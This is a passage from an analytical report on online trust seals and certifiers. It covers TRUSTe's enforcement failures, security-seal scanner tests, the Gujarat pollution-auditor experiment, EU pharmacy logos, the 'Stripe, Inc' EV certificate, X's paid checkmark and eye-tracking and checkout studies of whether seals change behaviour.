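These checks took time. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants and had issued only 631 privacy certificates when Edelman wrote. It then closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had chosen to take part. The top annual fees were similar, $7,000 for BBBOnLine and $7,999 for TRUSTe, so a site owner could get a TRUSTe seal for about the same money and with less work. If readers cannot tell a strict seal from a lax one, the stricter certifier has higher costs but no more to offer site owners.

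BBB also had a reliability seal, with about 50,000 members, whom it scrutinized less closely. Edelman found these members somewhat less trustworthy than the holders of the privacy seal. This suggests that BBB's name was not enough to keep standards high once it certified sites in bulk.

### After the seal is granted

TRUSTe rarely removed members, and Edelman reports only two revocations in its first ten years. From January 2003, TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints from users. According to its own published reports, none led it to require a change in a member's practices, conduct an on-site audit or revoke a seal. TRUSTe said that complaints had led to severe sanctions, citing its public termination of Gratis Internet, which New York's attorney general later sued. But TRUSTe had cleared Gratis after an investigation in 2004, and the state's case revealed that the company had sold the personal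 details of 7.2 million users.

Scheduled rechecks could have caught problems that nobody complained about. In a complaint announced in November 2014, the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of these rechecks between 2006 and January 2013, while claiming on its website that it recertified every company each year. The FTC also objected that TRUSTe had let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe (2014) said that the missed reviews were for clients with multi-year agreements and made up less than 10% of those due, and that it had since fixed the process.

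TRUSTe paid $200,000, about as much as 25 clients would pay in a year at the top fee Edelman lists. The order, which the FTC (2015) made final the following March, prohibits TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process. The case was about TRUSTe's promise to recheck the companies it certified, so a certifier that promised fewer checks could legally have done the same work. The FTC did not have to show that any certified company had mistreated its users.

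New York's attorney general brought a case that dealt more directly with the quality of the checks. TRUSTe ran a programme through which companies could show that they complied with the US law on children's online privacy. The state alleged that TRUSTe's scans for tracking software had left out most or all of the children's pages on its customers' websites, according to InfoLawGroup's *NY AG Settles with TRUSTe Over its COPPA Safe-Harbor Program* (2017). When the scans found trackers, TRUSTe allegedly accepted clients' assurances that these were legal. Hunton (2017), a law firm, puts the number of customers at 32. TRUSTe paid $100,000 and agreed to scan more thoroughly. Its chief executive said that the case concerned the period before the FTC's order became final, according to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Settles Probe Over Children's Privacy Certifications*.

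MediaPost also reports that the same attorney general had accused four companies of letting outsiders track children on their sites. Viacom, Mattel and Jumpstart paid a total of $835,000, while Hasbro, which took part in TRUSTe's programme, paid no fine. If Hasbro avoided a fine because of its certificate, the certificate was valuable to the company whether or not any parent noticed it. A site owner who wants legal protection has little reason to look for the strictest certifier.

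HONcode's reviewers had a better record of keeping certified sites to their rules. In *Evolution of health web certification through the HONcode experience*, Boyer, Baujard and Geissbuhler (2011) report that reviewers warned sites that no longer complied and could withdraw the seal if the owner did not fix the problem. In a 2008 study with the French health authority, 89% of certified sites still met all eight principles six to eight months after certification, compared with 0.6% of French health sites that had never applied. Reviewers had told the certified sites what to add, so the gap does not show that those sites were better to begin with.

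### Security seals and what the scanners missed

Software can recheck a site every day at little cost, which might solve the problem of missed reviews. Sellers of website-security seals work this way. They scan a client's site for weaknesses that attackers could use, and clients who pass display the seal. *Clubbing Seals*, a 2014 study by Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues, examined ten such sellers, whose prices ranged from $84 to $2,388 a year.

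The team built an online shop with twelve deliberate flaws and bought seals or got free trials for it from eight of the ten companies. Each of the eight found fewer than half of the flaws its service covered. The best found five of eleven, and two found none. Four missed a textbook flaw that let visitors run commands on the shop's database. Three general-purpose scanning tools already on the market found five or six of eleven, at least as many as the best seal company.

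The sellers' real clients were no safer than other sites, as far as the researchers could tell from outside. They found 8,302 sites with seals, matched 2,238 of them to unsealed sites of the same type and similar popularity, and checked both groups for nine signs of good or bad security practice. Only three signs differed significantly between the groups, and two of those favoured the unsealed sites. These signs are only indirect evidence of whether an attacker could get in, so the researchers also asked 1,000 sealed sites for permission to attack them. Nine agreed, though these volunteers may not be typical. Within a working day per site, the researchers found severe flaws in seven of the nine, and in three of the four shops they could order goods at prices they chose themselves.

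Removing a seal could help attackers. If a client did not fix a flaw within a grace period, usually a few days, seven of the ten companies replaced the seal with an invisible image. An ordinary visitor would have no reason to worry about a page without a seal, but an attacker could see from the page's code that the seal had vanished and conclude that the site probably had an unfixed weakness. Van Goethem and colleagues checked all 8,302 sites daily for two months and saw the seal appear or disappear on 333 of them. On another 189 it was invisible throughout, although some of those contracts may have expired. An attacker could also learn what the flaw was by buying a seal for their own site, recording the scanner's test requests, and sending the same requests to the victim's site.

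Site owners could also recognise the scanners by their internet addresses and show them a clean version of the site while showing everyone else a different one. The same trick would work against a certifier of health information whose software always visits from the same address. The owner could show the software a correct dose table and give readers a different page.

A certifier of articles has less reason than a security company to hide that it has withdrawn a seal. Announcing that a page about fever lost its seal for giving a wrong dose warns readers and gives attackers nothing to exploit, so removing the seal silently mainly protects the client.

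### Who funds the checks

Few of the early health rating schemes lasted. In 1998 Gagliardi and Jadad found 47 schemes but could evaluate only the 14 that published their criteria. By 2001, six of those 14 still operated, four had closed and four had become directories. Only three of the other 33 still worked. Logos often stayed on display after the organisations that had awarded them were gone, and readers could not tell from the logo that nobody was checking any more. Some of these logos were on Healthfinder, a website of the US Department of Health and Human Services.

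HONcode lasted much longer. By the end of 2010 it covered more than 7,400 sites in 102 countries, according to Boyer and colleagues. In France publishers paid nothing because the national health authority, the Haute Autorité de santé, shared the costs with HON, according to its *La certification des sites informatiques dédiés à la santé*. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported 552 certified French sites after a year. Free certification makes the certifier depend on its funders for money instead of its applicants.

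The fees that HON introduced in 2014 could not have covered much. If each yearly recheck took 80 minutes, as the average review did, rechecking 7,400 sites would take almost 10,000 hours a year, the work of about six full-time reviewers. A non-profit site's 50-euro fee would come to 37.50 euros per hour of review, and that money would also have to cover complaints, software and management.

*Health On the Net Foundation 'permanently discontinued'* (Cherian, 2023), a post to an online forum on health information, quoted a notice on HON's website that the service would end permanently on December 15, 2022, because "it is no longer possible to maintain it". The notice did not explain why. Al-Shorbaji, a retired director at the World Health Organization, wrote on the same forum that HON's Célia Boyer had warned more than a year earlier that it might close for lack of funding. His account is second-hand,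 but it is consistent with the funding figures.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Edelman suggested making certifiers liable for negligent certifications. At the time, TRUSTe told users in its terms not to rely on its seal at all, and BBBOnLine disclaimed liability in its own. Edelman also proposed that regulators publish complaints about certified sites, as the US Department of Transportation does for airlines. Neither idea has been tested on web seals. The best evidence on how to make paid inspectors more honest comes from inspections of factory pollution in India.

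Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, barred them from auditing one factory for more than three years in a row, and could remove any who filed false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and taking and analysing all the required samples would have cost most of them considerably more, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

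Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories. They assigned about half at random to the new rules, which changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
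- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning and typically within two weeks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely the readings matched those of the engineers. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also took readings at some of the factories under the old rules. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Factories under the new rules also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest made the largest cuts.

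Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the factories with the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from picking more honest auditors. The improvement was also incomplete, because auditors under the new rules still placed 39% of particle readings just below the legal limit, where the engineers found only 14%.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as one package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes support each other. For example, if factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with spot checks. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own. They also cite Strobl and Xia, who compared credit ratings from an agency paid by the companies it rates with ratings from one paid by investors.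 The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

The regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 and began using them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a funder of the research. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also credits the experiment for the reform.

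### Selling seals for AI-era content

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. Gujarat's factories had to submit to an audit, and the regulator could cut off their water and electricity, but a website owner who dislikes an assigned reviewer can give up the seal or buy one elsewhere. The Gujarat reforms would therefore improve a seal's pass ratio but do little to change who applies. To change the application ratio, someone would have to make certification compulsory for a whole group, such as every clinic that a health service funds, or make the seal worth more to good sites than to bad ones.

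Language models are likely to increase the share of applications that come from throwaway sites. They make it easier to write a plausible site and fill in the application, and owners of throwaway sites stand to gain most from this. A certifier that accepts a signed declaration, as the Authors Guild does for human authorship, has no check of its own to screen out these applicants. Separate fees and identity checks for each site would deter people who own many throwaway sites.

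Random rechecks are especially effective against such owners if the certifier can tell which sites belong together. Suppose it rechecks 20% of sites a year, as in Gujarat, and withdraws all of an owner's seals if one site fails. If the rechecks always find the fault, an owner with one bad site has an 80% chance of keeping its seals for a year, while an owner with ten has about an 11% chance (0.8^10). The reviewer should visit unannounced and from an address that the site cannot recognise, because an owner can now replace every page between annual reviews or show the reviewer a different page.

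Reviewers also need something definite to recheck. The engineers in Gujarat could repeat an auditor's reading with the same instruments. A second clinician can recalculate a paracetamol dose, but would struggle to recheck a claim that a site is "trustworthy". Certifiers who want to pay reviewers for accuracy will have to certify facts that two people can check independently.

The certifier can collect fees from all applicants, including those it rejects, and pay reviewers from a common pool at a rate that covers the work. This removes the reviewer's reason to please a client, but the certifier still loses income when members leave. Buyers and readers could judge its independence better if it published how many applicants it rejected, how many members it removed and why. It should also put an expiry date on every seal and set money aside for closing down, so that its logo does not stay on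 pages after reviews have ended.

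## How seals are copied, bought and imitated

A certifier that screens its members carefully can still lose control of its seal. A site owner who never applied can copy the image, and an applicant can pass the certifier's checks under a name that readers mistake for someone else's. The certifier may start selling the seal to anyone who pays, or a site owner may invent a certifier and award itself a seal. These problems need different defences, since a public register of members can expose a copied seal but doesn't help against a misleading name.

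### Copied pharmacy logos

A fake seal on an online pharmacy can harm buyers directly, because they may take whatever it sends them. Since 2015, online pharmacies in the EU have had to display a common logo with a national flag. When regulators unveiled the design, they implied that a logo alone would be easy to fake (Gaffney, 2014, *New Logo to Help EU Regulators Crack Down on Online Peddlers*), so they linked it to each country's list of legal sellers. The European Medicines Agency's *Buying medicines online* tells shoppers to click on the logo and confirm that the pharmacy is on the list.

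The link stops a fraud only if the shopper clicks it and checks that the page belongs to the regulator, since a fraudulent shop can link its copied logo to a copied register. The shopper must also check that the web address on the list matches the shop's, because the logo may lead to the genuine entry of a different pharmacy.

Most shoppers don't know there is a logo to click. For *The benefits of online access to prescription medicines*, Jervelund, Basalisco and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,000 online shoppers in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden in autumn 2023, and 77% were unaware of the logo. One of the researchers works for an alliance that promotes safe online pharmacies, and the paper argues for wider online sales. It doesn't report how many people click the logo. After the researchers explained the logo and the rules behind it, respondents in four of the five countries became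 more willing to buy prescription medicines online. Explaining the logo could backfire if shoppers learn to look for it but not to check it, because a copy would then reassure them too.

Shoppers respond to official labels. Medical Xpress (2024) describes a survey in Italy and Spain in which people sorted online adverts for medicines into legitimate and illegal ones. They recognised 63% of the legitimate adverts but only 43% of the illegal ones in Italy and 42% in Spain. Assuming everyone chose one answer or the other, they accepted about 57% of the illegal adverts, so they were only about 1.1 times as likely to accept a legitimate advert as an illegal one. The absence of a label showing health ministry authorisation influenced them most, and a forged label would remove that cue.

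The damage from copying depends on how many unreliable sites do it. Let *s* be the share of reliable sites with the genuine seal, *u* the share of unreliable sites with the genuine seal, and *f* the share of the remaining unreliable sites that paste in a copy. For a reader who does not check the register,

likelihood ratio = s ÷ (u + (1 − u) × f).

The invented certifier from the first section sealed half of all reliable pages and a tenth of unreliable ones, so reliable pages were 5 times as likely to carry its seal. If a tenth of the remaining unreliable pages copied the seal, that ratio would fall to about 2.6 for a reader who didn't check the register. If 44% copied it, the ratio would fall to 1, and the seal would be useless to that reader. A reader who checked the register properly would recognise the copies and still get a ratio of 5.

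Reliable counts of forged pharmacy logos are scarce, but even a low rate of forgery could matter because there are so many illegal sellers. *Using the advantages and avoiding the risks*, a Swedish survey paper, cites an estimate by the Alliance for Safe Online Pharmacies that about 35,000 active websites sell medicines worldwide and that more than 95% of them are illegal. If 5% were legal and all 1,750 of these displayed a logo, and one in twenty of the illegal sites copied it, about 1,660 logos, or almost half of the total, would be fake.

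A missing logo can mislead as well. In the UK, where the regulator's logo is voluntary, every site in the 2023 sample of *Online availability of antibiotics from within the UK* was registered, but not all displayed the logo. Registration did not guarantee good practice either. The regulator reported in 2022 that only 72% of the online pharmacies it had inspected met all its standards.

A logo is unlikely to help buyers who want to avoid legal pharmacies because they would ask for a prescription, since these buyers aren't looking for a logo. *Combating Sale of Counterfeit and Falsified Medicines Online* describes a 2011 campaign in Germany that used decoy websites to attract such buyers, warn them about fakes and direct them to legitimate sellers.

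The United States had a comparable seal much earlier. The National Association of Boards of Pharmacy (NABP), which represents the state regulators, launched its Verified Internet Pharmacy Practice Sites programme in 1999. The seal linked to NABP's own website, so it too mainly protected people who clicked on it. NABP later added a restricted web address, a mark that a fraudster cannot copy and paste.

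### A second company called Stripe

A website needs a digital certificate to set up an encrypted connection. An ordinary certificate shows only that its holder controls the web address. The issuer of an Extended Validation (EV) certificate also checks the legal identity of the company behind the site. Browsers used to display the company's name beside the address, often in green, so that customers could tell a bank from an impostor.

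In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll showed how an impostor could pass this check. He registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky, although the well-known payment processor of that name is incorporated in Delaware. Comodo, a certificate issuer, granted the new company an EV certificate. The company cost $100 and the certificate $77, according to Carroll's account, quoted by Bramus (2018) in *Extended Validation Is Broken*. The work took less than an hour, and the certificate arrived about 48 hours after incorporation. Apple's Safari browser made the problem worse by displaying the company's name in place of the web address. Willison notes in *Extended Validation is Broken* that an attacker would not even have needed a convincing address.

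The certificate was genuine and gave the correct legal name of a real company, but a company name is unique only within its own register. A customer who saw "Stripe, Inc" had no reason to think it meant a company registered in Kentucky.

The issuers disagreed about how to respond. Comodo revoked the certificate in March 2018, then apologised. The company, now called Sectigo, explains in *On Comodo CA’s Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate for Kentucky-based Stripe* that its rules forbid impersonation but that Carroll had made no known attempt to deceive anyone. The site contained an essay criticising EV certificates. Sectigo promised to train its staff to look for deceptive, criminal or harmful use of a name shared with another company. Under such a policy, an issuer may act only after somebody has misused the certificate.

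In April 2018 Hardeman (2018) complained on a Mozilla mailing list that another issuer had certified the same Kentucky company. Another participant replied that the certificate fully complied with the guidelines. Hunt reports in *Extended validation certificates are really really dead* that a third issuer, DigiCert, refused Carroll's application because of unspecified "risk factors". DigiCert's caution gave customers little protection, because an applicant it refused could go to another issuer and get the same display in the browser.

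Apple dropped the company name from Safari in 2018, and Google and Mozilla announced in 2019 that Chrome and Firefox would move it out of the address bar. Mozilla gave Carroll's demonstration as one of its reasons, noting that 18 months had passed without a fix (Thayer 2019, *Intent to Ship*). Google's researchers had also found that users did not behave more cautiously when the name was missing (see the next section). Apple's reason was that a company's name is less closely tied than the web address to the site a user wants to visit. Even accurate names could confuse people. Hunt points out that The SSL Store, which resold EV certificates, had one in the name of "Rapid Web Services".

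Some people objected in the discussion under Thayer's post. Jakob Bohm, an IT manager, argued that Firefox should have shown more of the certificate, since it displayed the company's name and country but not its state. The state would have distinguished the two Stripes only for customers who knew where the real one was incorporated. Bohm had a stronger case for keeping the country. If a phisher abroad registers the name of a local bank, a foreign country code may alert the bank's customers, which a plain padlock would not do.

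Peter Gutmann, another participant, replied that a decade of data had shown no security benefit from EV certificates and that criminals could readily buy them. He also compared the EV requirements that the issuer Verisign published in 2008 with its 1996 requirements for an older class of certificate, and found them practically identical. In his view, the industry had let its checks become cheap and weak, then sold the original checks again at the original price.

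A health certifier could make the same mistake as Comodo. Someone could incorporate a company in another jurisdiction under the name of a famous children's hospital, and a reviewer who looked only for a valid registration would approve it. The certifier could reject names confusingly similar to those of known institutions, as trademark offices do. It could also print the approved web address on the seal, so readers could compare it with their browser's address bar.

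### The blue check goes on sale

Twitter originally gave its blue check to accounts that were "active, notable, and authentic", so that users could tell a celebrity or public body from its imitators. In November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter began selling the blue check for $8 a month without verifying buyers' identities.

On 10 November a Twitter account with the blue check and the name and logo of Eli Lilly, an insulin maker, announced that insulin was now free. The impersonator had bought the badge and did not have to get past a reviewer. Eli Lilly had to apologise from its real account, and Twitter soon suspended sales of the badge for about a month. Geels, Graßl and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual lab coats*, write that many readers believed that week's impersonators and that the share prices of the imitated companies fell as a result. A fall on a single day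 can have other causes, but the confusion among readers is reason enough for concern.

Twitter, now X, began removing the old badges from non-paying accounts in April 2023. According to X, a subscriber now needs a display name, a photo, a confirmed phone number, recent activity and no signs of deception to get a badge. An account that changes its name or photo temporarily loses the badge until staff have reviewed it. This makes it harder to buy a badge under one name and switch to another. But X states that the badge does not mean X has verified the holder's identity.

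The European consumer organisation BEUC objects that X changed the meaning of the badge without changing its appearance. Users still often call these accounts "verified", so new holders can exploit a reputation that earlier holders built, much as Edelman thought later members of TRUSTe did. BEUC adds that subscriptions start at $3 a month, a trivial sum for a successful scammer, although X's cheapest tier does not include the badge. It also says X appears to boost posts from badge holders. X advertises higher placement of replies as a benefit of subscribing, so a buyer gets more readers along with the badge. BEUC claims that nearly all the dubious investment accounts in a user's feed have the badge, but this is an impression, and it gives no count of how many badge holders are scammers.

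The European Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, for the deceptive design of its checkmark, an inadequate public archive of advertisements, and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data. The Commission found that the checkmark exposed users to scams, including impersonation fraud (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*).

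*European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025), a summary by the Polish regulator UKE, explains that the DSA does not require platforms to verify their users. But the DSA forbids platforms to suggest falsely that they have done so. As in the US case against TRUSTe, the company's offence was misdescribing its checks, not making too few.

X appealed its €120m Digital Services Act fine to the EU's General Court in February 2026. By March it had paid the fine while still contesting it and had proposed changes to the checkmark, according to TechCentral.ie's *X pays €120m fine to Europe over Digital Services Act violation* (2026). X now calls badge holders in the European Economic Area "Premium" instead of "verified", and describes the situation there as "business as usual".

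In July the Commission accepted an action plan from X that a board of national regulators had judged insufficient. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) describes measures on advertisements and researchers' access to data but does not mention the checkmark. BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026) notes that the agreement did not end the appeal. Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026) reports that on 24 September the US Justice Department said it had applied to support X in court, and the Commission replied that it was ready to defend its decision. The court had not ruled by then.

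Whatever the court decides, a new label may not help readers who recognise the badge by its shape. A certifier that lowers its standards could avoid confusing them by replacing the symbol with a different one.

### Awards from invented certifiers

A site owner can also make up a seal instead of copying or buying one. Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, displayed a security award on its home page. In 2015 hackers published the details of millions of its users. When the privacy commissioners of Canada and Australia investigated, the company admitted that it had fabricated the award. In *Journey to an extended validation certificate*, Hunt thinks the award probably gave many visitors more confidence in the site.

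Inventing a seal is in some ways safer for a fraudster than copying one. If a shop copies the EU pharmacy logo, a regulator has a reason to pursue it, and the shop's absence from the official list exposes the fraud. An invented seal has no rightful owner to complain. Readers may not notice the difference, since the students in Burkell's study expected seals they had never seen before to involve accuracy checks.

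### Marks in the web address

A certifier can avoid the problem of copied pictures by putting the mark in the web address. Only US government bodies may register an address that ends in .gov, and NABP reserves .pharmacy for pharmacies and related businesses that it has vetted. A fraudster can copy every image on a .pharmacy site but can publish the copy at a .pharmacy address only by getting NABP's approval or breaking into an approved site. The operator of the domain can also withdraw the mark everywhere at once by suspending the address, whereas a logo stays on a page until someone removes it.

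The reader still has to know which part of an address identifies its owner. An invented address such as "medicines.pharmacy.example.com" belongs to whoever owns example.com, and "health-gov.com" is not a government address. Phishers often use such addresses. A restricted ending also marks a whole site, so it doesn't show whether a doctor checked a particular page last week or nobody has opened it for years.

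The operator must also keep impostors out. In 2019 the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that a researcher had obtained a .gov address by posing as the mayor of a small Rhode Island town. The researcher filled in a form and copied the letterhead from the town's website. Outsiders can also misuse a genuine address. In 2023 scammers uploaded adverts for hacking services to several US state and local government sites.

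In 2000 the World Health Organization (WHO) applied to run .health as a trusted domain for health information, with quality and ethical standards for anyone who wanted an address there. ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, turned it down. When ICANN invited applications for new domains again in 2012, the applicants for .health were commercial companies. WHO's member states and public health researchers called for safeguards, but the domain went to a company that opened it to general buyers in 2017. A .health address gives readers no assurance that anyone has reviewed the site, though it may look like a sign of medical review.

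Even with control of the domain, WHO would have needed someone to assess and recheck applicants from every country, with all the burdens that HONcode's reviewers faced. A narrow domain is easier to run because its operator can consult an existing list. NABP can check whether a pharmacy has a licence, but no register lists every publisher of reliable health information.

### Cloned sites

Copying a whole website used to take some technical skill. In July 2025 Okta, a company that sells login software, reported that attackers had used v0, an AI tool that builds websites from written instructions, to imitate real sign-in pages. The attackers stored copies of the impersonated companies' logos on the same hosting service as the fake pages, which may have made the pages look less suspicious. Okta's researchers reproduced the method with simple prompts.

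These were login pages, but the same tools could build an online pharmacy with a copied logo and a matching imitation of the regulator's register. The fake register matters more than the fake pharmacy because it fools shoppers who follow the official advice and click the logo. Software could partly solve this problem by automatically checking a shop's address against the genuine register, if regulators publish their lists in a machine-readable form.

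That comparison would not expose a fake certifier. A language model can write a plausible code of conduct, biographies for a review board, and a searchable list of members, none of which Ashley Madison's award had. The seal on a fever page could then link to a well-kept register in which every entry matches. A careful parent would also have to check the certifier, for example by looking for its name on the website of a health ministry whose address they already know.

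## Whether readers notice seals and act on them

Few readers check a seal thoroughly. In 2001, Eysenbach and Köhler, two researchers in Heidelberg, watched people search for health information, and nobody clicked on a seal. Their study, *How do consumers search for and appraise health information on the world wide web?* (2002), began with three focus groups, in which 21 internet users described how they judged a health website. The participants said they looked for an official source, a professional layout, clear writing and scientific references. Some also wanted a third party's endorsement, and one suggested that the health ministry should check the content.

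Six months later the researchers gave 17 people, six of them from the focus groups, eight or nine medical questions each and recorded their searches. The 16 people whose logs survived visited 375 sites, some of which carried HON's logo, but nobody clicked it or looked for information about who ran a site. Afterwards the researchers asked 12 participants where they had found each answer. The participants could name the site or the organisation behind it for only 18 of 86 answers (21%), and could say what kind of owner the site had for 20 (23%). The sites had disclosed these facts, but the participants had paid no attention to them. Six searches about abortion law ended on an Austrian or Swiss site, and the person realised that the site was foreign in only three of them.

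A reader can see a logo and take it into account without clicking on it, so clicks can undercount the readers who use it. Eysenbach and Köhler also do not report how many sites had the logo. Their participants were few and worked under observation. They also had no personal stake in the answers, and someone with a frightening symptom might be more careful. But the volunteers were probably more experienced than most users, and three were nurses. Ignoring the logo probably did them little harm, since the researchers came across no gross misinformation. The search engine's ranking had also narrowed their choice, as 71% of clicks on search results went to the first five links.

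In *Consumer Evaluation of the Quality of Online Health Information*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reviewed 37 studies in which people explained how they judged health pages, and counted 165 signs of quality. People most often mentioned the site's owner or sponsor, agreement between several sources, the writing style, advertisements, the author and the design. Seals were not among the most common answers.

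### What eye trackers recorded

Harris, Sillence and Briggs (2009), in *The Effect of Credibility-Related Design Cues on Responses to a Web-Based Message*, used an eye tracker to find out whether people look at seals they don't click. They randomly assigned 85 women, mainly psychology students, to one of two versions of a website about alcohol and breast cancer. One carried HONcode and TRUSTe seals. The other had the same text with adverts, a drug company's sponsorship and a donation button. Women who saw the first version spent 0.95% of their viewing time on the HONcode seal and 1.8% on the TRUSTe seal, compared with 12.8% on the site's logo.

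The women rated the version with seals as more impartial and better designed. But immediately after reading, the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they accepted the message, how anxious they felt or whether they intended to drink less. A week later, heavier drinkers who had seen the seals reported cutting down more than those who had seen the adverts. Across all drinkers, consumption fell by 1.3 units a week in the group with seals and rose by 0.6 in the other.

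The seals may therefore have influenced women who barely looked at them. The adverts may equally have put off the other group. Nobody saw a page without seals or adverts, so the result fits either explanation. It was also one of many comparisons (P=.02), which makes a chance finding more likely, and it relies on the women's own reports of their drinking.

All the text in this trial was accurate. Harris and colleagues note that researchers still need to test the effect of credible design on pages with incorrect information. If a seal can make readers follow advice without examining the seal, it could also make parents follow the fever page with the misplaced decimal point, which would be safer to ignore. Harris and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Shon, Marshall and Musen (2000), in which awards displayed on a health page had little effect on how credible people found the information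 or how much of it they remembered.

Shoppers overlook seals too. For *Why Trust Seals Don't Work* (2012), Kirlappos, Sasse and Harvey tracked the eyes of 60 experienced online shoppers while they rated six websites, and 38% did not notice any of the seals. Shoppers who noticed a seal rated the site higher than it was rated without one. But in interviews, some of them said a seal made any website legitimate, a broader misreading than that of Burkell's students, who expected health seals to cover accuracy.

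### Company names and padlocks

Browser makers can run much larger experiments than these. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which Chrome hid the company names from Extended Validation certificates from some users, whose behaviour was compared with that of users who could still see them. Most measures of behaviour did not change. Google concluded that users did not hold back passwords or card details when the name was missing.

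The sites in this experiment were genuine, so users were not harmed by continuing. But the company name was also meant to protect customers who landed on a fake bank page, because they would see that the bank's name was missing from its usual place. The experiment indicates that few people would have noticed. Health seals have the same weakness. A parent who opens an unsealed page about fever sees nothing unusual, because most pages have no seal.

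Many people took the padlock icon in browsers as a sign that a site was trustworthy. It showed only that the connection was encrypted, which stops outsiders from reading what a user sends but reveals nothing about the honesty of whoever receives it. In a 2021 Google study, only 11% of participants understood precisely what the padlock meant. By then encryption was routine and nearly all phishing sites had a padlock too, so it did little to distinguish honest sites from dishonest ones. Google replaced it in Chrome in 2023 with a neutral settings icon.

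### Seals at the checkout

The strongest evidence that seals change behaviour comes from online shops. In 2007 a large seller of seals ran a randomised test on the websites of 493 clients, most of them small or medium-sized, and later gave the data to researchers. Its software showed the seal to about half the visitors and hid it from the rest. Özpolat (2011), in *Two Essays on Trust in Supply Chain Management*, analysed 288,169 shopping carts from this test.

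| | Seal displayed | Seal hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Carts | 142,497 | 145,672 |
| Carts that ended in a purchase | 35,704 | 33,940 |
| Share completed | 25.1% | 23.3% |

The difference is 1.8 percentage points, or about 7.5% more completed purchases, which is too large to attribute to chance in a sample of this size. After adjusting for factors such as shop size and product type, Özpolat estimates that the seal raised the odds of completion by 15.5%, compared with about 10% in the raw counts. He uses the higher figure to calculate that a shop with sales of $1 million would gain about $112,000. The raw counts imply a gain closer to $75,000, if the seal does not change the average purchase size.

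Small shops gained the most from the seal. Özpolat estimated that it raised the odds of a purchase by about 32% for a shop with almost no sales, but made practically no difference for a shop with sales of $3.2 million, one standard deviation above the average. This fits the idea that a seal stands in for a reputation. Large retailers such as Amazon displayed no seals.

New customers also responded more than returning ones. Özpolat could identify returning customers only if they had entered an email address, which left 137,162 carts. In this group, the seal raised the odds of a purchase by about 48% for someone who had never bought from the shop and by about 7% for someone with three earlier purchases. These percentages are less reliable than the main result because the seal may have led more people to continue to the email form. It appeared for 52% of these carts, compared with 49.5% of all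 carts.

Shops with one or two other seals completed more sales than shops with none, but more than three seemed to do harm. Özpolat suggests that a row of logos may confuse shoppers or make a shop look desperate. But the shops chose how many seals to display, so less trustworthy shops may have collected more. Özpolat and Jank (2015), in *Getting the Most out of Third Party Trust Seals*, also found that more than two seals could reduce purchases. They report that the seal worked better for expensive carts, but only in the later stages of a purchase. Özpolat's dissertation had found no such effect.

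Data on carts exclude everyone who left a shop without choosing anything. *The Value of Third-Party Assurance Seals in Online Retailing* (Özpolat and colleagues, 2013) reports on another randomised test by a seal provider, which covered 9,098 shopping sessions at a single retailer and again found that the seal made a purchase more likely.

Both tests relied on companies that sell seals and benefit from a favourable result. Random assignment protects against some of the bias this might cause, but not against a company choosing which tests to share. The seal in the larger test could also come with services such as a bond on the purchase. Some shoppers may have responded to the chance of getting their money back, which a seal on a medical article cannot offer.

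More importantly, the tests measured whether people bought, and a seal can increase sales without helping anyone choose a better shop. All 493 shops had passed the seal seller's checks, so the tests never exposed shoppers to an uncertified shop with a copied logo. To learn whether seals protect buyers, researchers would need to check how many of the extra purchases arrived as described.

### Prices and reputations

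If buyers value a seal, sellers who have one may be able to charge more. Mai, Menon and Sarkar (2010), in *No Free Lunch*, compared sellers' prices for electronic books, audiobooks and textbooks, and found that sellers with privacy seals charged more for similar products. The researchers controlled for other seller characteristics, but sellers did not receive seals at random, so better service or a stronger brand could still explain part of the difference.

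Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2014), in *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*, reduced this problem by comparing nearly identical listings on eBay's British site from sellers whose certification status differed. eBay's "top rated seller" badge increased demand, with the largest effects for sellers with short records, in crowded markets, and where few competitors had the badge. The larger effect for sellers with short records matches Özpolat's finding on small shops. The larger effect where few competitors had the badge implies that it becomes less effective at attracting buyers as more sellers get it.

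eBay awards its badge on the basis of how sellers have treated previous customers. A certifier of health pages has no similar record, since a site's owner rarely learns whether a reader followed its advice or what happened next.

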